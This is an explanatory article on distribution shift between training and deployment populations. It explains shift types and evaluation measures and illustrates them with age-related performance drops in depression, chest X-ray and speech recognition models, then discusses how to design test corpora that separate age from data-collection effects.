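# Distribution shift between training and deployment populations

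## Two populations, one unchanged model, and the measures used

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers use to build a machine-learning model and the data people later apply it to. It is a common reason why a classifier that did well in its developers' tests does worse in a clinic or another country. Often the two sets of data come from different populations, which may differ in age, sex, health or how their data were recorded. Anyone who wants to use the model on the second population needs to know how accurate it will be there.

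Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models*, trained a language model on transcribed speech from Americans with a mean age of 30 to predict who would score above the usual cut-off on a depression questionnaire. On new speakers from the same younger group, it reached an AUC of 0.83 (AUC is a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On people from a retirement community, it reached 0.76 with no retraining or tuning. The developers called the loss "modest" and had expected worse. Whether the model is robust depends on what else changed between the two groups, and on several things that AUC doesn't measure.

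The younger speakers' recordings are the source corpus. They were used to train the model, except for those of some speakers held back for a reference test. Seniors are the target population, the group on which somebody wants to use the model, and the 687 recorded sessions from 161 of them are the target corpus. A portability test runs the unchanged model on the target corpus and compares its performance there with its performance on the held-out source data. The drop is source performance minus target performance on the same measure, here 0.828 − 0.761 = 0.067. Medical statisticians call this kind of test external validation. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, insist that the tester apply the model as its developers specified it, without refitting it to the new data.

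### Three ways for two populations to differ

Write X for the model's inputs (the words of a transcript) and Y for the outcome (depressed or not, by the questionnaire). Let P stand for the source population's distribution and Q for the target's. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, count any difference between P(X,Y) and Q(X,Y) as dataset shift. They were trying to tidy up a field in which some papers said that covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) alone and at least one said that it changes it. Their solution starts from the two ways of factoring a joint distribution,

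P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y),

and classifies a shift by the factor that moves.

Under *covariate shift*, P(X) ≠ Q(X) but P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X). For example, older speakers might talk more about grandchildren and less about job interviews, while people who say the same things are equally likely to be depressed whatever their age.

Under *label shift*, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(Y) ≠ Q(Y) but P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y). For example, depression is less common among older people than among adolescents. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) found it in 19.2% of people aged 12 to 19 and 8.7% of those aged 60 and over in a US national survey. The difference between these age groups would be label shift if depressed people talked the same way at every age, and people without depression did too.

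Under *concept shift*, P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X), meaning that the probability of an outcome given the same input differs between the two populations. For example, complaints of bad sleep and no energy might point to depression in a 25-year-old but more often to heart disease in a 75-year-old.

These definitions overlap, because label shift also changes P(Y|X). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person is depressed given their words equal the odds in the population multiplied by a factor that depends only on the words. If a transcript implies a 50% probability of depression in a group with the teenagers' 19.2% prevalence, it implies a probability of about 29% in a group with the over-60s' 8.7% prevalence. Everyone's odds shrink by the same ratio, so a developer who knows the new prevalence can correct for it by multiplying the odds by that ratio. Concept shift in the proper sense is any change in P(Y|X)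 that remains after this correction, and it has no general fix. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "concept shift" for cases where P(X) does not change. They set aside cases where P(X) and P(Y|X) both change, which they considered rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Such cases are probably not rare among human populations. Ageing changes what people talk about, which illnesses they have and how common depression is, all at once.

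The type of shift also depends on which inputs the developers chose. Suppose bad sleep means different things at 25 and at 75, and the deployment population is older. A model that receives age as an input faces a covariate shift, because there are more old people but the rule is the same, while a model that receives only words faces a concept shift. Adding age to the inputs helps only if the source corpus contains enough old people for the model to learn the rule. When the age ranges barely overlap, there are too few people of the same age to compare, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the existing definitions of a shift in P(Y|X) are then ill-defined.

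### What AUC counts

Suppose a model scores six people. The three with depression get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three without get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a person who has depression with one who doesn't. The 0.9 is higher than all three scores in the other group, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than all but the 0.7. The person with depression therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair.

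The depression result therefore means that the model ranks about 83 of every 100 such pairs correctly among younger speakers and 76 among seniors. The same change looks larger when expressed as errors, which rise from 17 in 100 to 24, an increase of about two fifths. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) write in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that there is no AUC value above which a model can be called useful.

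### From a ranking to a decision

To decide which scores to act on, a clinic picks a decision threshold and flags everyone at or above it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. In the six-person example, a threshold of 0.5 correctly flags two of the three depressed people and wrongly flags one of the other three, so sensitivity and specificity are both 2/3. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases specificity to 1 but lowers sensitivity to 1/3. AUC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds, not just the one the clinic uses.

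Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be chosen by weighing the harms of each kind of error, not by finding a statistical optimum. In their example, a model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate extensively whenever that risk is 10% or more accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated properly. Rutowski and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity at a threshold where the two are about equal, roughly 0.75 among younger speakers and 0.70 among seniors.

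Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the people to whom a calibrated model gives a 10% risk, for example, about 10% should turn out to have the condition. AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues show this by dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100. The AUC stays at 0.91, but even a woman at extreme risk would now fall below the threshold for extensive surgery.

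Real failures are subtler. Riley and colleagues used 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The AUC was 0.81, and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted. Yet the model overestimated the risk for patients with predicted probabilities above 0.2, for whom the estimate matters most.

Prevalence, the share of the population with the condition, is the other thing that AUC leaves out. Fix sensitivity and specificity at 0.75 and apply the same model to 1,000 people in each of two populations:

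| | 30% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 225 | 75 |
| People without the condition | 700 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 225 |
| Share of flagged people who have it | 225 of 400 (56%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |

The AUC is the same in both columns. It is calculated from pairs of one person with the condition and one without, so it does not depend on how common the condition is. But a flagged person's chance of having the condition falls from better than even to one in four.

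In the seniors' corpus, 30% of sessions were positive for depression, more than three times the national rate of 8.7% for people over 60. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.70, half of the flags in a group with a 30% rate are correct. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a group with the national rate, about 18% of the flags would be correct.

### Which measure moves under which shift

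Sensitivity, specificity and AUC depend on how scores are distributed among people with the condition and, separately, among people without it. They are therefore properties of X given Y, whereas calibration is a property of Y given X. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) derives two theorems from this difference. If only P(Y) changes, sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same and calibration generally fails. If only P(X) changes, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, provided that the target population contains no kinds of input missing from the source. Its AUC can still rise or fall, because AUC depends partly on case-mix, the spread of easy and hard cases in a sample.

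In the depression result, prevalence was similar in the two corpora (26.7% and 30%), and the theorems imply that even a large difference in prevalence alone could not have lowered the AUC. Unless the drop is sampling noise, something else differed too.

Some evidence suggests that real models behave this way, but it is limited. Van Amsterdam expected AUC to vary less for diagnostic models, where the disease usually causes the inputs, than for models that forecast an outcome from its causes. In data on 1,170 external tests of 342 cardiovascular models, the relative change in AUC varied about eight times as much for the forecasting models, but only 16 of the tests were of diagnostic models.

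Pure label shift may also never occur with depression. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models populations in which prevalence falls because the average of an underlying trait falls while the cut-off stays fixed. Sensitivity then drops and specificity rises, with variation of 30% across the range. Depression measured by questionnaire fits this model because it is defined by a cut-off of 10 on a scale from 0 to 24. In a healthier group, a larger share of the people above the cut-off are likely to be only just above it, and they will be harder to distinguish from those just below. The table's assumption of fixed sensitivity and specificity is therefore a simplification that is useful for showing the effect of prevalence alone but risky as a forecast.

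### New people or a new population

Developers nearly always report a test on people who were not in the model's training data. The conclusions such a test can support depend on where those people came from. The usual terms, reproducibility and transportability, come from Justice and colleagues, whose definitions *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers* quotes. Reproducibility is accuracy among new patients from the same population, and transportability is accuracy among patients from "a different but plausibly related population". The 0.83 for younger speakers measures reproducibility, and the 0.76 measures transportability.

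A random split of one dataset into training and test halves can detect overfitting, where a model has learned accidents of its training data, but not distribution shift. Apart from sampling error, both halves have the same P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X), so none of the three shifts can appear. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to the common habit of calling the two halves independent, because both come from the same source even though no patient appears in both.

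In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) used records from a large stroke trial to predict death within 14 days, and compared random splits with tests in a country left out of training. With 5,000 training patients, they estimated an AUC of 0.782 for new patients from the same countries and 0.772 for patients in a new country. The averages were close, but the 95% interval was about twice as wide for a new country (0.665 to 0.881) as for the same countries (0.730 to 0.833). The random split therefore gave a fairly good estimate of the model's average performance across new countries, but a poor one of its performance in any particular country.

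A separately collected dataset may not test a model on a different population either, since the new people may be much like the old ones. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, built a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg and tested it on three outside samples. For one of these, a second model trained to tell the outside patients from the original ones had an AUC of only 0.56, barely better than guessing. A good result on that sample was therefore evidence of reproducibility, even though the sample was external.

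Tests on any kind of outside data are still uncommon. Alpers and Westphal searched the abstracts of 2025 publications on clinical prediction models and found that about 14% described such a test. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that a favourable result in one new setting does not justify calling a model "externally valid", and that developers should look at how performance varies across many places and over time.

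## How age and other population differences make a classifier worse

Developers need to know what caused a shift, as well as its type, to repair a model or guess beforehand whether it will fail. Most of the evidence comes from models trained on adults and tested on children, and from speech technology used with older people.

### A feature changes its meaning

Doctors can check a chest X-ray for cardiomegaly, an abnormally large heart, by measuring the ratio of the heart's width to the chest's. This ratio is higher in healthy young children than in healthy adults, so doctors accept a higher ratio in children. A model that has learned the adult rule should therefore wrongly diagnose cardiomegaly in healthy children, and more often in younger ones.

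Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, found that neural networks trained on mostly adult X-rays gave more false positives the younger the child. They trained the same kind of network separately on four sets of X-rays, one from Vietnam, one from Spain and two from the United States, and set each network's decision threshold to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity on data from its own source. They then ran all four networks on X-rays of healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a hospital in Vietnam, so every positive result was false. The correlation between age and false positive rate was −0.93 in these children, while healthy adults showed no consistent relation between the two.

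Children's images have less contrast because radiographers use less radiation on them, but matching the contrast of the images did not fix the problem. The country does not explain it either, since the pattern held for networks trained on each dataset, including the Vietnamese one. The anatomical explanation is still an inference, because the experiment did not vary the heart-to-chest ratio itself, but the explanation does predict the direction of the error and its dependence on age. The study does not show how many enlarged hearts the networks would miss in children, because none of the children had one.

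This is concept shift. The same ratio implies disease at 40 and health at 1.

A commercial tool for reading adult chest X-rays shows a similar pattern. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, tested it on 958 children and found an AUC of 0.96 at ages 7 to 14 but 0.91 at ages 2 to 6. Sensitivity was about the same in both groups (86% and 88%), but specificity fell from 90% to 74%, so the younger children's extra errors were false alarms. The researchers suspect that one cause is the thymus, a gland in the upper chest that is large in early childhood and whose shadow can look like an enlarged heart.

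### Another condition swamps the signal

Depression can narrow a speaker's pitch range and weaken the voice, and so can cognitive decline, which is common in old age. A flat voice is therefore weaker evidence of depression in a group where many people have some cognitive decline.

In *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments*, Jeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) studied 89 Koreans, with a mean age of 78, who had mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. They recorded each person up to three times, a year apart, and gave a depression questionnaire and a cognitive test each time. Everyone read the same passage aloud, so only the sound of the voice could distinguish them. The researchers took 88 acoustic measurements from each of the 209 recordings and divided the measurements into seven groups.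 They trained a classifier on each group of measurements and tested it on people left out of its training.

Each classifier's score is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gets 0.5. The pitch measurements, among the most widely studied markers of depression in the general adult population, got 0.512. Formant measurements got 0.747. Formants are the resonances of the throat and mouth that make one vowel sound different from another. All 88 measurements together got only 0.655, so including the uninformative ones lowered the score.

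The clearest sign of swamping is in the speech timing measurements. These were associated with depression after the researchers controlled for age and gender (p = 0.004), but much less clearly after the researchers also controlled for the cognitive score (p = 0.066). A classifier using timing would have been partly detecting cognitive decline. Pitch had no association with depression, perhaps because ageing changes pitch so much.

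Jeon and colleagues infer that models trained on younger adults "may fail" in this population. Their experiment suggests this but doesn't show it, because they trained and tested within a single group and never tested a model trained on younger adults on that group. They also had no older speakers with normal cognition, so they could not separate the effect of impairment from the effect of age. Sex also mattered, as 43 of their best model's 48 false positives were women.

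*A deep learning-based model for detecting depression in senior population* (Lin, Liyanage and colleagues, 2022) reported an earlier result that looks more encouraging. The researchers warned that older voices are hoarser and closer to those of people with depression, but their model, trained on Mandarin speakers with an average age of 34, reached a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 81% on 103 people aged 50 to 65. This is only weak evidence that age does not swamp the signs of depression, because the training corpus included speakers up to 70 and the test group was not very old. The researchers also excluded anyone with another mental disorder, and they compared diagnosed patients with healthy controls, so the hardest cases were missing.

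### Inputs absent from the training data

A model can fail on inputs unlike anything in its training data, even if the rule that determines the right answer hasn't changed. For example, the edge of a lung is defined the same way in babies and adults, but on a baby's X-ray the lungs look triangular, the diaphragm sits higher and the heart takes up more of the picture.

Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies that ran adult-trained models on children's scans without retraining. One, by Candemir and colleagues, tested software that outlines the lungs. It used the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the software's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1, and the software scored 0.95 on adults. On children its score depended heavily on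 age:

| Age | Adult model unchanged | Model adapted to children's lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| 2 to 10 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 11 to 17 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Eighteen of the 20 studies reported that performance fell, and it was consistently worst in children aged two and under. It fell most for detecting lung nodules, small round growths that can be an early sign of cancer. Sensitivity was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children.

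In one of the 20 studies, Hardie and colleagues compared two nodule detectors at a setting that allowed two false positives per scan. An older system built on hand-designed features found 84% of nodules in adults and 68% in children. A deep-learning system did better in adults (96%) but worse in children (53%). The review attributes the lower detection rates in children to nodule size, which averaged 5.4 mm across in children and 11.0 mm in adults. Small nodules are harder to find at any age, so some of the drop may reflect a harder mix of cases. In another of the studies, a commercial detector found 39% of teenagers' nodules on thin-slice scans, but 68% when the researchers excluded nodules too small for the software's specification.

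In both exceptions, the inputs were close to the adult ones. In one, a model that classifies thyroid nodules on ultrasound had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93 in young patients, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in earlier adult studies. The young patients had a mean age of 15.5, and at least most of their nodules measured 5 mm or more. However, a model can still perform worse on patients who are nearly adults. A different thyroid model, tested on patients with a median age of 17.5, kept its sensitivity of about 87%, but its specificity fell from 52% to 36%.

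The other exception was software that outlines organs in the head and neck before radiotherapy. Its accuracy did not differ significantly between children and adults, but it fell when patients lay in an unfamiliar position. When they lay face down or rotated instead of in the standard position, the software's Dice score for some organs fell to between 0 and 0.1 in both age groups.

The count of 18 falls in performance in 20 studies overstates the evidence somewhat. Many of the adult figures, including the 68–100% for nodules, come from earlier reports on other patients, so the comparison can't separate the effect of age from other differences. The tasks are also too varied for their results to be averaged. Laborie and colleagues count 16 separate groups of children, but according to their tables, two pneumonia studies used the same 5,856 X-rays from Guangzhou and two organ studies used the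 same 359 CT scans. One of the 18 falls is doubtful because the model, which analyzed brain scans, had a higher Dice score in young children (0.82) than in adults (0.72 to 0.76).

Comparisons between children of different ages within one study are more convincing because the model and the expert readers stay the same. Shin and colleagues tested an adult chest X-ray tool on 2,273 children's X-rays, and 81.5% of its wrong diagnoses were in children aged two and under. In a later test, the tool's AUC was above 0.97 for every type of lesion, but at the adult threshold it found only half the cases of collapsed lung in that age group.

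### An earlier processing step fails

Many classifiers receive data that another program has already processed. A depression model that works on transcripts, for example, often depends on a speech recogniser. If the recogniser misses words, the model's predictions can get worse even when depressed people in the new population talk like those in the old one.

Word error rate, the usual measure, is the number of words the recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR*, Ying, Shankar and colleagues (2025) measured it for Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, and for OWSM, an open model that they trained further on children's speech.

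| Word error rate by age | 4 to 7 | 8 to 10 | 11 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large, not adapted to children | 43.9% | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| OWSM, trained further on children | 9.0% | 7.3% | 1.8% |

The youngest children are clearly the hardest for Whisper. Oddly, it does better on children aged 8 to 10 than on those aged 11 to 15, and Ying and colleagues suspect something in its undisclosed training data. Their filtering may also have contributed, since one of their corpora contains only children aged 8 to 10, and they removed from it every utterance on which a version of Whisper got more than half the words wrong.

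Recording conditions account for some of the apparent effect of age. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes a study of preschool classrooms in which error rates were similar for adults (14.7%) and children (15.0%).

Old voices can be breathy, hoarse, quiet and slow, and *Back to Basics* (2026) notes that working-age adults dominate the standard speech corpora. Error rates for older people are often high. In *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested recent recognisers on YouTube recordings, and the best had an error rate of 13.5% on older adults' English and 17.9% on children's. They had no matching set of working-age speakers, so the figures do not isolate the effect of age. Accent could matter more than age, since the lowest error rate on Scottish English in the same benchmark was 23.7%.

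*Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025) reports that Whisper's error rate was 4% on Dutch adults and 12% on older people. The first group was reading aloud, while the older people were chatting with a health chatbot, so the difference may not be due to age alone.

The effect also depends on the recogniser. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rates of any age group with Whisper models and the lowest with Qwen3 models. For this group, one Whisper model had an error rate of 11.8%, while one Qwen3 model had a rate of 2.8% on the same data. Age may matter more among the oldest speakers. *WildElder* (2025) found that error rates for Chinese speech were fairly stable between ages 70 and 85 and clearly higher after that.

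A classifier's accuracy can depend on which words the speech recogniser misses, as well as how many. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) found that Whisper's error rate on older people's spontaneous speech was only 8.6–10.1%, but that it tended to delete hesitations. A model that had learned to use hesitations as a sign of depression would lose some of that evidence.

Transcription errors can also be more frequent among the people a classifier is meant to find. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that Whisper is less accurate for older adults with dementia, and links the errors to features such as a quieter voice. In the Korean recordings, Jeon and colleagues tried to classify depression using only Whisper's word and character error rates and scored 0.645, almost as high as with all 88 acoustic measurements.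 The error rates could help a classifier that receives them, but a classifier that receives only transcripts may get its least accurate ones from depressed people.

### The label measures something different

Researchers often test depression models against labels based on questionnaire scores. If the questionnaire works differently in older people, a model's measured performance changes even if the model detects depression as well in them as in younger people.

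The main worry is physical illness. The PHQ-8 is a common depression questionnaire with eight items, each scored from 0 to 3. Three items cover sleep, tiredness and appetite. *Evaluating context effects on PHQ-8 somatic item scores* explains that chronic illness can cause the same symptoms and so might inflate the scores. Someone with heart failure and no depression could in principle get nine points from these three items, one short of the usual cut-off of 10.

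Labeling physically ill people as depressed could lower a model's measured AUC even if its ability to detect depression stays the same. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.83, and one in five of the people whom the questionnaire labels positive in a new population is physically ill and not depressed. Suppose also that the model's scores for those people have the same distribution as its scores for everyone else without depression. The model then does no better than chance in pairs that include one of them, so the measured AUC becomes 0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.76. That equals the whole drop between younger speakers and seniors in the study by Rutowski and colleagues, although the calculation does not show that mislabeling caused the drop in that study.

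To find out whether a questionnaire works differently by age, researchers compare people of different ages with the same overall level of a symptom and look for items that one age group endorses more readily. *Psychometric validation of the Chinese version of the PROMIS-29 profile* did this for a general health questionnaire given to people with several chronic illnesses. Two of the four sleep items, on refreshing sleep and trouble falling asleep, worked differently for people under 60 and people aged 70 to 79, but none of the tiredness items did.

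Such differences do not always make the total score less accurate. In *Revisiting the Geriatric Depression Scale*, people aged 75 and over more readily endorsed three of the ten items, on memory problems, worthlessness and hopelessness. The scale still identified depression about equally well in the younger and older groups, with AUCs of 0.839 and 0.832. The AUC varied far more with where people were recruited, from 0.861 in the community to 0.695 in clinics.

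The direct evidence suggests that the PHQ-9, which adds one item on suicidal thoughts to the PHQ-8, measures depression in the same way across age groups. *Internal structure and factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire −9 (PHQ-9)* found this in Argentina, and *Depressive symptomatology in Brazil* found it in Brazil. But the oldest group in the Argentine study was everyone over 50, only 518 of nearly 6,000 people, so the test could easily miss a problem confined to people in their eighties with several illnesses.

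### What more training data can cure

Unfamiliar inputs are the easiest problem to fix with data. In the review by Laborie and colleagues, an organ-outlining model trained on adult scans had Dice scores between 0.07 and 0.65 for different organs in children aged two and under. The same kind of model trained on children's scans scored at least 0.78 for every organ in every age group. Training on adults' and children's scans together worked about as well as training on children's scans alone, and did not significantly reduce accuracy on adults. However, children's scans are hard to get. Erdman and colleagues found that children make up less than 1% of the patients in public medical imaging datasets that report age.

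Developers can also reduce a classifier's errors without collecting more data. Ying and colleagues repeated the recordings of under-represented ages during training, and one model's error rate on children aged 4 to 7 fell from 10.5% to 7.8%.

When speech recognition causes the errors, the recogniser usually needs the new data, because retraining the classifier on bad transcripts cannot recover the missing words. That data does not always have to come from the target group. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* included recognisers trained further on older Dutch speakers, but the general-purpose Whisper performed best.

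If a feature means different things at different ages, a classifier can learn to account for this when its inputs indicate age, even indirectly. A toddler's chest X-ray looks very different from an adult's, so a network trained on both could learn a separate rule for each.

Changing the decision threshold is an easier remedy, but a less dependable one. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best cut-off for children was 44.5 on the tool's scale of 0 to 100, compared with the 15 recommended for adults. Using the higher cut-off raised specificity from 82% to 92% but lowered sensitivity from 88% to 80%. Shin and colleagues, using an earlier version of the tool, set a separate cut-off for each type of lesion and arrived at values below 15 for three types. Agarwal and colleagues had set a single cut-off for any abnormality, including enlarged hearts. There may therefore be no single threshold that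 suits children in general.

More recordings will not help much when another condition hides the vocal signs of depression. If pitch carries no information about depression in people with cognitive impairment, a corpus ten times the size will not change that. With more data, a model could learn to ignore pitch and rely on formants, but to improve it further the developer needs a different kind of measurement, such as a cognitive test taken at the time of the recording.

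When the label is faulty, training on more data with the same label can make a classifier worse. A model retrained on older people's questionnaire scores would learn to count tiredness caused by heart failure as depression, yet its AUC measured against those scores would rise. The remedy is to get a better label, such as a psychiatrist's diagnostic interview, for at least some of the people in the target corpus.

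## Choosing test corpora so that age is not confused with how data were collected

Researchers rarely record younger and older people in the same way. They might recruit younger people through an app and older people through a clinic, ask one group to chat and the other to read aloud, and use different microphones and questionnaires. Two corpora that differ in age therefore usually differ in how they were collected too, including recording length, labelling and number of sessions per person. If a model does worse on the older people, the drop could come from their age, the collection design or both, a problem statisticians call confounding.

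*Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) reports an average error of 42 years for a model that estimates age from brain scans, when it was trained on HCP, a collection of young adults' scans, and tested on ADNI, a collection of older people's. The scanners and scanning protocols also differed between the two collections, so we can't tell from this result how much each difference contributed to the error.

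The way data are collected can greatly affect a classifier's results even when the data do not differ in age. For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) recorded 67,842 people in the UK and trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 from the recordings. Many participants came from the national testing programme, where most people took a test because they had symptoms. Infection was therefore much more strongly correlated with symptoms in the study (0.66) than in the general population (about 0.15), so a classifier could do well by detecting a cough. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.846 on held-out participants, but 0.733 on a test set they assembled to resemble the general population. If that test set had also been older, a tester might have attributed the drop of 0.11 to age.

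### One protocol in both populations

The strongest design collects both corpora in the same way, as Rutowski and colleagues tried to do with their younger speakers and seniors. Differences in devices or tasks then can't explain a drop in performance.

In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) tested five models that recognise facial expressions on studio photographs of 171 adults, who each posed the same six expressions under the same lighting. The models were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31.

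However, a shared protocol does not make the two groups' expressions equally easy to recognise. Human raters were also 8.6 points less accurate on the older faces, so some of those expressions were probably harder to read. The models also contributed to the difference in their accuracy. When Wang refitted only the last layer of each model on older faces, a gap of 11 to 21 points shrank to 4 or less.

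This design also can't separate age from whatever comes with it, such as illness, medication or the decade in which people grew up. That matters to a scientist studying ageing, but less to a clinic that wants to use the model on older patients, who will have those illnesses and take those drugs.

### Age bands within each corpus

When the protocols differ, a tester can still learn something if each corpus contains some people of both ages. The tester divides each corpus into age bands and calculates the AUC separately in each. Here is an invented example:

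| AUC | Under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Source corpus | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Target corpus | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Suppose the source corpus is mostly young and the target corpus mostly old. Younger people in the source corpus score 0.83, and older people in the target corpus score 0.76. Most of this 0.07 drop comes from something other than age, because older people score only 0.02 lower than younger people within either corpus, while the target corpus scores 0.05 lower than the source corpus within either age band. Someone who compares only the two main groups can't see this and may attribute the whole drop to age.

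If the figures were 0.77 for older people in the source corpus and 0.82 for younger people in the target corpus, the conclusion would be reversed, with age accounting for 0.06 of the drop and the corpus for 0.01. If both figures were 0.82, neither age nor the corpus would do much harm alone, and 0.05 of the drop would appear only when they occurred together. This could happen if the target corpus was collected with a phone app that older people found hard to use. The drop could not then be divided into a share due to age and a share due to the corpus.

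The AUC for a whole corpus also counts pairs of one younger and one older person, so it is not an average of the AUCs in its age bands. If depression is more common among the younger people and the model gives them higher scores, those pairs raise the overall AUC even if the model is no better within either band. The tester should therefore compare the four cells with each other rather than with the overall figures.

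The main difficulty is that corpora usually contain almost no data from older adults performing set activities or younger adults going about ordinary life. Khayami, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults*, studied models that use a smartwatch's movements to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. One of their corpora has 14 younger adults, who performed set activities, and one person aged 62. The other has 13 older adults with a mean age of 71, who wore the watch through a week of ordinary life, and two people aged 20 to 31.

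The researchers trained and tested six kinds of model within each corpus. On a measure that combines missed and false detections, the models scored 24 to 45 points lower on the 13 older adults than on the 14 younger ones. The 62-year-old's scores varied from model to model in broadly the same way as those of the older adults in the other corpus, which Khayami and colleagues take as a sign that age contributes to the gap. But they averaged 21 points higher than the older adults' scores, which suggests that how the data were collected also contributes a lot. Neither conclusion is secure, because both depend on one person. The two younger people in the older adults' corpus could not provide the reverse comparison, because they had no recordings of lying down or running and the researchers left them out of the scores.

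People in the small cells may also be unusual for their age. A 75-year-old who signs up for a study through an app is probably healthier and more used to technology than most 75-year-olds.

### Matching and weighting

A tester who can't fill all four cells can pick people from the two corpora who have similar recorded characteristics. Matching on age and sex shows how large a drop can be without any difference in age. Matching on sex, severity of depression, length of recording and every other recorded characteristic except age brings the comparison closer to one of age alone. Weighting keeps everyone but counts some people more heavily, and Debray and other statisticians have proposed it for splitting a drop into its causes.

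Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, took 296 people from each of two British brain-scan studies, UK Biobank and Cam-CAN, and matched them on age and sex. The two studies used scanners from the same manufacturer and very similar protocols. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell men's scans from women's:

| Accuracy | Tested in the same study | Tested in the other study |
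|---|---|---|
| Trained on UK Biobank | 84% | 78% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, brain size removed | 81% | 62% |
| Trained on Cam-CAN | 81% | 81% |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, brain size removed | 78% | 74% |

The worst drop, 19 points, was between groups with the same ages and the same proportion of women. A tester comparing young and old people across these two studies could easily have mistaken such a drop for an effect of age. The drop also depended on the direction of the test and on how the researchers prepared the scans, so it would be hard to estimate once and subtract from later results.

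Researchers can match groups only on recorded characteristics. When Coppock and colleagues matched infected and uninfected people on age, gender and symptoms, their classifier's AUC fell to 0.619, and they suspect that some of its remaining ability came from unrecorded differences, such as background noise.

Matching on a model's inputs also does not correct for concept shift. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes a model developed at four hospitals and tested at a fifth. The model still performed differently at the fifth hospital after the researchers matched the patients on its inputs. A likely explanation is that patients with the same inputs had different outcomes there.

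### Several outside corpora, or only one

Testing the model on several outside corpora is weaker than matching, but it shows how much performance varies across them. If the model does badly on every older corpus, whatever the device or task, and well on every younger one, age is a plausible cause. If it does badly on some corpora of each age, collection design is the more likely cause.

de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, had records from 14 studies of patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. They left out each study in turn, fitted the same kind of model on the other 13, and tested its predictions of how well patients would recover. The AUC averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52, little better than guessing, to 0.84. Some of the studies were small, but chance does not explain the extremes, which came from studies of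 327 and 1,500 patients with 95% intervals of 0.45–0.59 and 0.82–0.86.

Age can't explain much of this range either, because the mean age in all 14 studies was between 51 and 57. If corpora of the same age can differ by 0.32, a drop of 0.07 between one younger and one older corpus would be unremarkable. Speech corpora may vary less than these trials and hospital registries, but a tester with only one outside corpus can't tell whether they do.

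Most testers nevertheless have only one outside corpus. Riley and colleagues note that most external validation studies use data that already exist or are easy to collect locally. Testing on one such corpus measures the combined effect of every difference between it and the training corpus. That total is useful if the model's intended users will recruit, record and label in the same way as the people who collected the outside corpus. Testers can learn little from it about the effect of age, or about how the model would perform in a clinic with different equipment.

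### How to measure the difference between two corpora

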